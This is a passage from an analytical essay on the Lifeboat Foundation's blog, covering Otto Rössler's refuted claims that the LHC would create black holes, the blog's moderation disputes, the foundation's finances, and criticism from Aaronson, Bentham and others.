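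Rössler gave a fuller answer in a July 2012 post, which the archive shows next to *Party Like It's 1912…* by Matthews (2012), a piece about films with lifeboats. He listed three unknowns: how often cosmic rays hit white dwarfs hard enough, how often a hit makes a black hole, and how far the black hole travels before something stops it. He proposed a test, saying that the LHC was safe if astronomers found extremely old, cold white dwarfs.

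He deserves credit for proposing a test, but it could hardly have shown that the collider was safe. It depended on finding white dwarfs older than the accepted age of the universe, and on the standard view none exist. He would have taken their absence as a sign of danger if his own theory of cryodynamics, which implies a much older universe, was correct. In the same post he described quarks as a kind of lepton, which is an elementary mistake because physicists class the two as separate families of particles.

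The campaign meets the definition of pseudoscience used earlier. Rössler constantly asked for a refutation and promised to apologise if he got one, but he would not engage with the calculations his critics gave him.

### Disclaimers, deletions and accusations

In the spring of 2012, Rössler's posts filled much of the blog's existential risks category. Page 149 of the category has ten posts from that period. The page shows no bylines, but judging by their content, Rössler wrote five, Kerwick two and other people three. One of those three, the Lifeboat Foundation's *Risk Assessment is Hard (computationally and otherwise)*, is a thoughtful essay on why people cannot simply tackle the biggest risks first. With a budget of 80 units and risks that cost 50, 40 and 35 to remove, starting with the biggest removes 50 units of harm, while choosing the two smaller ones removes 75.

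Kerwick began to moderate Rössler more firmly that spring. In a post signed "Tom — Web Admin", he said he had cleaned up posts by a contributor who regularly lowered the blog's standards. A reader, Peter Howell, had complained about offensive material, and Rössler had compared CERN to "urinating soldiers". Kerwick apologised to Rössler and told him to improve his behaviour.

Other posts stayed up with a disclaimer from "Web Admin" that they expressed "individual sentiment" and did not reflect the views of the foundation or of scientists in general. In one of these, "Nil Nocere, Dear CERN!", Rössler accused Giddings, Mangano and CERN's director, Rolf-Dieter Heuer, of scientific fraud and of "consciously risking Armageddon".

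His evidence for fraud was that Giddings and Mangano had not cited papers he sent them in 2008, but leaving out a paper one considers wrong is not fraud. It is odd that Kerwick removed the crude comparison and kept the accusation, since accusing named people of a crime is more serious.

Rössler had gone further in late 2011, when he accused Heuer in a post on the Lifeboat Foundation blog of "being worse than a Nazi" if the experiment continued. He titled another 2011 post *OSAMA BIN CERN* and attached the abstract of his Telemach paper. When commenters objected to this language, he said his accusations applied only if CERN refused to refute him. Some readers feared that he would inspire violence. They also asked Kerwick to remove someone else's comment that they took as a call to murder scientists.

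Rössler complained that Kerwick "innocently censors my best blogs". Kerwick replied that he had only taken the posts offline and could return the text or restore it, and that he was "not under mandate to censor". Commenters asked who could expel Rössler and got no clear answer. One commenter advised Rössler to start his own blog, where nobody could delete his work, but he said that "fleeing" was never good advice.

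Kerwick was in an awkward position because he removed Rössler's posts and was also his main opponent in the debate. But he did not speak for CERN, and LHC-Kritik, a network of the collider's critics, listed Kerwick's paper beside Rössler's in a press release on the blog as one of the latest studies "demonstrating risks" from the LHC.

Moderation did not end the dispute. In a post from 1 November 2012 in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Archive for the ‘existential risks’ category*, Rössler thanked Kerwick for having "deleted all my latest postings" and for requesting a "substantiated" one. Rössler responded with a list of seven features of black holes that CERN had supposedly ignored, and an appeal to President Obama.

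Steve Nerlich, a member of the foundation's space settlement board, was the only other contributor to the late 2011 posts. He shared a podcast explaining why the LHC would not kill anyone. The foundation seems never to have commissioned a review of Rössler's claims.

### The end of the campaign

Rössler was still posting in April 2015, and he wrote nine of the ten entries from that February to April in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Archive for the ‘particle physics’ category*. By then he had largely replaced Telemach with "c-global", the idea that the speed of light is the same across the universe and not just wherever someone measures it. In the Lifeboat Foundation's *Public Lecture to the Youth of the World*, he promised a Nobel prize to the first young physicist who could prove him wrong. He took c-global to mean that space does not expand, that there was no Big Bang and that black holes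 are stable at any size. He still wanted CERN to stop the LHC and update its safety report.

He also kept asking for a safety conference. He often said that on 27 January 2011 the Cologne Administrative Court had called for one, though in one 2012 post he wrote that the court had rejected it. That April he proposed in a comment that CERN and the Lifeboat Foundation hold a joint conference, and soon afterwards he posted that he would be grateful to be allowed to speak at it.

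His post of 10 April 2015, on cryodynamics and the Big Bang, may not have been his last, and it is unclear when or why he stopped. He had written in February that he was old and had few years left. The blog was also filling up with links at about that time, so his posts would have become harder to notice in any case.

LHC-Kritik was still objecting on 24 April 2015, when it called the restart of the LHC "a sad day for science and humanity". It wanted risk specialists from outside CERN to assess the collider, which was a more reasonable demand than Rössler's. CERN's safety group had worked inside the organisation, although a committee of external scientists endorsed its report. According to Scientific American's *Revisiting Doomsday at the LHC*, the collider went through three safety assessments before CERN turned it on.

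The group's later arguments were weaker. In the Lifeboat Foundation's *Why it is dangerous to build ever larger big bang machines* (2019), LHC-Kritik opposed CERN's plan for a collider 100 km around. It suggested that humanity may not have heard from alien civilisations because they all destroyed themselves with particle colliders. The group described no mechanism, only a "very unexpected effect" that current theory does not predict.

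## What did critics object to, and do their objections hold?

Critics of the Lifeboat Foundation have written far more about the foundation and its founder than about the blog. They are largely right that the foundation achieved little. Their complaint about its politics has some basis, but politics explains little of what the blog published. Very few critics have explicitly said that the blog mixed serious discussion of risk with pseudoscience, and the evidence that it did is mainly in the blog's archive.

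### What the foundation achieved

In a *New York Times* article of July 2010, the journalist Ashlee Vance quoted Sonia Arrison, a writer on the Lifeboat Foundation's advisory board, who called the foundation "basically a Website, that raises money for various things". Arrison may not have meant this as criticism. In *Bloomberg Businessweek* in December 2011, Vance reported that the foundation had raised more than $500,000 in total and spent most of it on conferences and papers. Vance found it "unclear how far along any of these projects is", referring to the shields and similar programmes.

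A harsher article about the foundation was already circulating by then. In March 2011, users of LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, debated the article, which they attributed to the AI researcher Richard Loosemore. In the passages they quoted, the author called the foundation "spectacularly ineffectual" and said that nothing seemed to happen on its boards, but that it was very good at raising money and giving Klien a high profile.

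The foundation's tax filings are consistent with a tiny organisation. A LessWrong user who went through them found that it received about $36,000 in donations in 2010 and paid $25,000 to independent contractors. The accomplishments it listed that year included $4,000 of website design and $600 of educational videos. In 2011 it took in $50,200 and paid Klien $29,800. That was about 60 percent of its income, but modest pay for someone who had reported working 60 hours a week the year before. The user noticed nothing obviously wrong with the expenses in the earlier filings.

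Loosemore's verdict was still a little too harsh. The foundation took over the Alliance to Rescue Civilization, a group that wanted to keep a record of human civilisation on the Moon. It published *Visions of the Future*, an anthology that the *Financial Times* reviewed, and in 2018 it paid to fly classroom experiments on a high-altitude glider. These are respectable achievements for a small educational charity, but none of them protects anyone from a catastrophe.

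The money is harder to judge. Protos' *Lifeboat Foundation’s donations are a blast from crypto past* reports that the foundation received more than 1,100 bitcoins and 190 ether. In its other article, Protos reported that the wallets the foundation now lists are almost empty and that nobody knows what happened to "millions of dollars in bitcoin". How much the foundation made depends on when it sold. In April 2013 *Fast Company* put its bitcoin donations and pledges at $72,000, so an early sale would have raised far less than millions. Ordinary spending could explain the nearly empty wallets, but outsiders could not check because the foundation had filed no paperwork since 2016.

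The Lifeboat Foundation seems to have recovered the tax-exempt status that Protos said it had lost. A charity directory gives a ruling date of August 2024 and lists donations to the foundation as deductible. This matters to donors in the United States, but it isn't evidence of where the bitcoin went.

If Arrison was right that the foundation was mostly a website, the blog was a large part of what it produced. The quality of the posts matters more because the foundation's other programmes were weak.

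### Klien's essay and the dispute over Geller

On 13 August 2007 Klien published a guest essay called "Religion of Science" on Atlas Shrugs, the blog of Pamela Geller, an American campaigner against Islam. He argued that faith in science had become a religion and that accelerating technology would soon give it the power to kill on a huge scale. He wrote that no alien civilisation had survived this religion so far, and that humanity needed self-sustaining colonies in space and elsewhere so that at least some people would survive.

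The essay became notorious for explaining how Klien meant to pay for them. He wrote that he had built the foundation "with a Trojan Horse meme". The foundation's mission statement opened by promising to encourage "scientific advancements", and he described this language as a coating that would help him gather resources from people who held the religion he feared.

Some LessWrong users doubted that Klien had written about a Trojan horse. One had found a 2007 article by Klien on Geller's blog that mentioned the "Religion of Science" but no Trojan horse, and wondered whether Geller had tampered with Klien's text. The same user thought it strange to leave such an incriminating document online for years. Another joked that nobody sane would label a Trojan horse as one.

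Klien probably wrote the passage. Its usual source is a copy of Geller's page archived on 27 January 2008, three years before the LessWrong debate, so nobody can have added the passage to win that debate. The archived copy cannot show whether Geller changed the essay before publishing it, but there is no evidence that she did, and Klien does not seem to have disowned it.

The plan was hardly secret. Two years earlier, Aaronson (2005) had described the foundation in *Missing the boat* as an organisation that advocated a "space ark". But Klien kept his opinion of science out of the mission statement, and a donor who gave money to encourage scientific progress could fairly feel misled. Little of that opinion reached the blog, however, and most of its contributors pass on science news because they find it exciting.

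Harry J. Bentham, who sat on the foundation's futurist board, objected to Geller's own place on its boards. He wrote on Beliefnet, a religion website, that people who treat Islam as a threat to civilisation cannot help to steer humanity away from disaster. He thought it might be necessary to call on Klien to remove her for the sake of the foundation's credibility. He was not ready to resign, and said that the foundation was entitled to its own views and that he had met useful people through it. Klien does not appear to have replied in public.

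Bentham also said that the foundation had produced no useful research and that much of its output on existential risk and nuclear terrorism resembled "works of neoconservative fiction". Some of the blog's posts from early 2007, which focused heavily on Iran and missile defence, fit that description, but later ones often don't. In an essay published on the blog in spring 2012, Clark Matthews used three films about shipwrecks to attack libertarians who "privatize public goods" and "run them into the ground". He also listed NATO deployments alongside asteroids as dangers that call for prudent planning. Klien's politics may have affected whom he invited, but he clearly did not make contributors share them.

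Patri Friedman, who worked on plans for floating cities, said in a comment on the economics site Econlib (2007) that he had refused a seat on the scientific board because of Klien's reputation. He relied on another man's accusation about the finances of an earlier project and offered no evidence of his own, so his comment shows only that Klien's reputation deterred at least one prospective board member.

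### Who criticised the content?

The LessWrong user who had read the tax filings made the most direct criticism of the blog, writing that Otto Rössler and another contributor, Matt Funk, "make any number of items on the crank checklist". The user had also unsubscribed after the blog began removing their comments. If that is accurate, the blog was, at least for a time, less open to its critics than to the people they criticised.

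Rössler was the worse of the two contributors, because he kept repeating a claim about physics after physicists had answered it. *On the Problem of Modern Portfolio Theory*, a long Lifeboat Foundation post that is probably Funk's, begins as a letter to "Family & Friends" and explains to his Aunt Charlotte why a man interested in human survival would take a doctorate in banking and finance. He answers that survival depends on sound economic theory and financial stability. The post is self-absorbed, and an editor would have cut most of the opening, but it presents an arguable opinion, not pseudoscience.

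Other writers criticised the same claims without mentioning the blog. A Scientific American columnist, for instance, called the story of a planet-eating black hole "nonsense" that kept circulating among crackpots. Criticism of the blog therefore has to be based on its own posts, and those from 2012 and early 2013 are enough to support it. In that period, the blog published accusations of fraud against CERN and announcements of new branches of physics alongside contributors' essays on how to think about risk.

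Two people who declined board seats doubted the foundation's whole subject. One of them, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, posted his refusal letter in October 2005. He thought the risk of self-replicating nanobots turning the planet into "gray goo" was small, and he considered climate change, the loss of forests and fresh water, and nuclear proliferation more pressing. He also argued that with such unlikely events nobody can tell which precautions would help. For example, a space ark might reveal humanity to hostile aliens whom only gray goo could defeat, and by then the goo would be illegal. Aaronson did not think this likely, but he had no idea whether it was more or less likely than the disasters Klien had in mind.

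A reader replied that an ark would also protect people against the dangers on Aaronson's list. Aaronson answered that a working ark was itself improbable. He cited the failure of Biosphere 2, a sealed habitat in Arizona, and the lack of interest in settling Antarctica, which would be far easier than settling space. His argument is strong against building expensive devices for imaginary emergencies but weaker against studying the risks, since research is how people find out which precautions work. It also does not cover asteroids, whose paths astronomers can calculate.

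The other refusal appeared on the blog itself, in the opening of an essay posted on 2 May 2017, *Why Silicon Valley Can’t “Disruptively” Vote Its Way To Digital Immortality*. The writer says that the foundation once invited him to join an advisory board, but that, like Groucho Marx, he did not want to belong to a club that would have him, especially as an advisor when he was only a graduate student. The post has no byline, but the writer is almost certainly Greg Fish, who ran the blog Weird Things, because he links to his own quarrel there with Michael Vassar, then president of the Singularity Institute.

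The excerpt is weak evidence that the Lifeboat Foundation's blog tolerated criticism. Whoever posted it filed it under "lifeboat", but it stops after three paragraphs, which include the joke about the foundation but not Fish's argument against much of the blog's futurism. Readers had to click through for that argument to the full version, Rantt's *Why Silicon Valley Can’t “Disruptively” Vote Its Way To Digital Immortality*. There, Fish says that believers in the Singularity, a predicted moment when machine intelligence transforms human life, choose their data to fit the theory and correct their failed predictions afterwards. He compares uploading a mind to rebuilding Tokyo, with its people and their memories, from a patchy road map.

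In the same essay on Rantt, however, Fish dismissed worries about malevolent AI because he believed people can control such machines "at their most fundamental levels", which nobody can do with today's large models.

### The case for an umbrella group

The best defence of the blog's openness is in "Risk Assessment is Hard", the spring 2012 essay on why nobody can simply tackle the biggest risks first. Its author pointed out that choosing which risks to remove on a fixed budget is the 0–1 knapsack problem from computer science. No known method solves every case of it exactly in a reasonable time, so the author did not expect individuals or governments to rank risks accurately for themselves.

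This part of the essay is overstated. A program can find the exact answer by working out the best use of every budget from one unit up, adding one risk at a time. With 50 risks and a budget of 1,000 units, that takes about 50,000 small steps, which a computer does in a fraction of a second. The method becomes slow only when the budget has to be measured in extremely fine units.

The main difficulty, as the author went on to say, is that nobody knows what numbers to put in. Existential risks have no track record for calculating a frequency, and no single unit measures every kind of harm. People also focus too much on sudden losses and too little on slow ones that they cause themselves. Some people will still investigate rare dangers for their own reasons, and their work provides protection that a rational planner might never have funded. The author saw the Lifeboat Foundation as an umbrella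 organisation for such people, who did not have to agree on which risk mattered most. The foundation was making "the bet that pooling those pursuits will serve us".

Aaronson had started from much the same ignorance and decided to stay out. The essayist's conclusion is better for a blog, because publishing a post costs almost nothing, unlike building a space ark. A strange idea could matter enormously if it is right, and wastes only a few minutes of a reader's time if it is wrong.

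But this argument covers only claims that nobody has tested properly. Once critics have shown that a danger is not real, it is no longer an unknown. In the essay's own terms, it is a risk of size zero and not worth paying to remove. The author also wanted "information systems" for "interrogating these findings", not just collecting them, but the blog collected claims indiscriminately and left commenters to question them.

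A defender could argue that experts are sometimes wrong, and that an editor who removes refuted claims will eventually remove a true one. That is a good reason to let someone make a claim once and return with new evidence, but it does not justify years of posts that ignore the opposing calculations. The foundation could have kept Rössler's warnings online with a link to the best reply at the top of each. Instead, it added disclaimers that the views were his own, which is true of every post on the blog, without explaining why he was wrong.

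Some of the criticism appeared in the blog's comments. In November 2011, a reader named Robert Houston corrected Steve Nerlich, who had relied on the cosmic-ray argument in his post *Eminent physicists who dismiss LHC conspiracy theories* (2011). Houston pointed out that, according to CERN's own safety report, the argument has a gap for uncharged black holes. Another critic, AnthonyL, had quoted the same passage of the report the day before. Nerlich had replied that the report was only working through every scenario anyone could dream up, but this did not address the gap.

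Houston then went too far himself when he said there was "no solid safety basis" left, because the magnetic fields of dense stars could keep cosmic rays out. AnthonyL had conceded that a few white dwarfs, perhaps five or six, do support the safety argument, and even one would count in its favour. A patient reader of the Lifeboat Foundation thread could learn a lot from this exchange, but nobody added the outcome to the post, so the reader would have to find it among remarks about "servile propaganda" and "superannuated fatheads".

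Openness may also do harm that the 2012 essay leaves out. *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that speakers with low credibility make their audience less willing to think about existential risk at all, even when what they say is true. If so, a crank on a blog about human extinction harms its careful contributors. This is plausible, but the size of the effect is hard to judge. Klien's invitation to Aaronson did meet with this reaction, and the first reader to comment on it asked whether it was a prank. That was more than a year before the blog's earliest known posts, so the blog cannot have caused the foundation's reputation for oddity, though it later gave people more reason to think the foundation odd.
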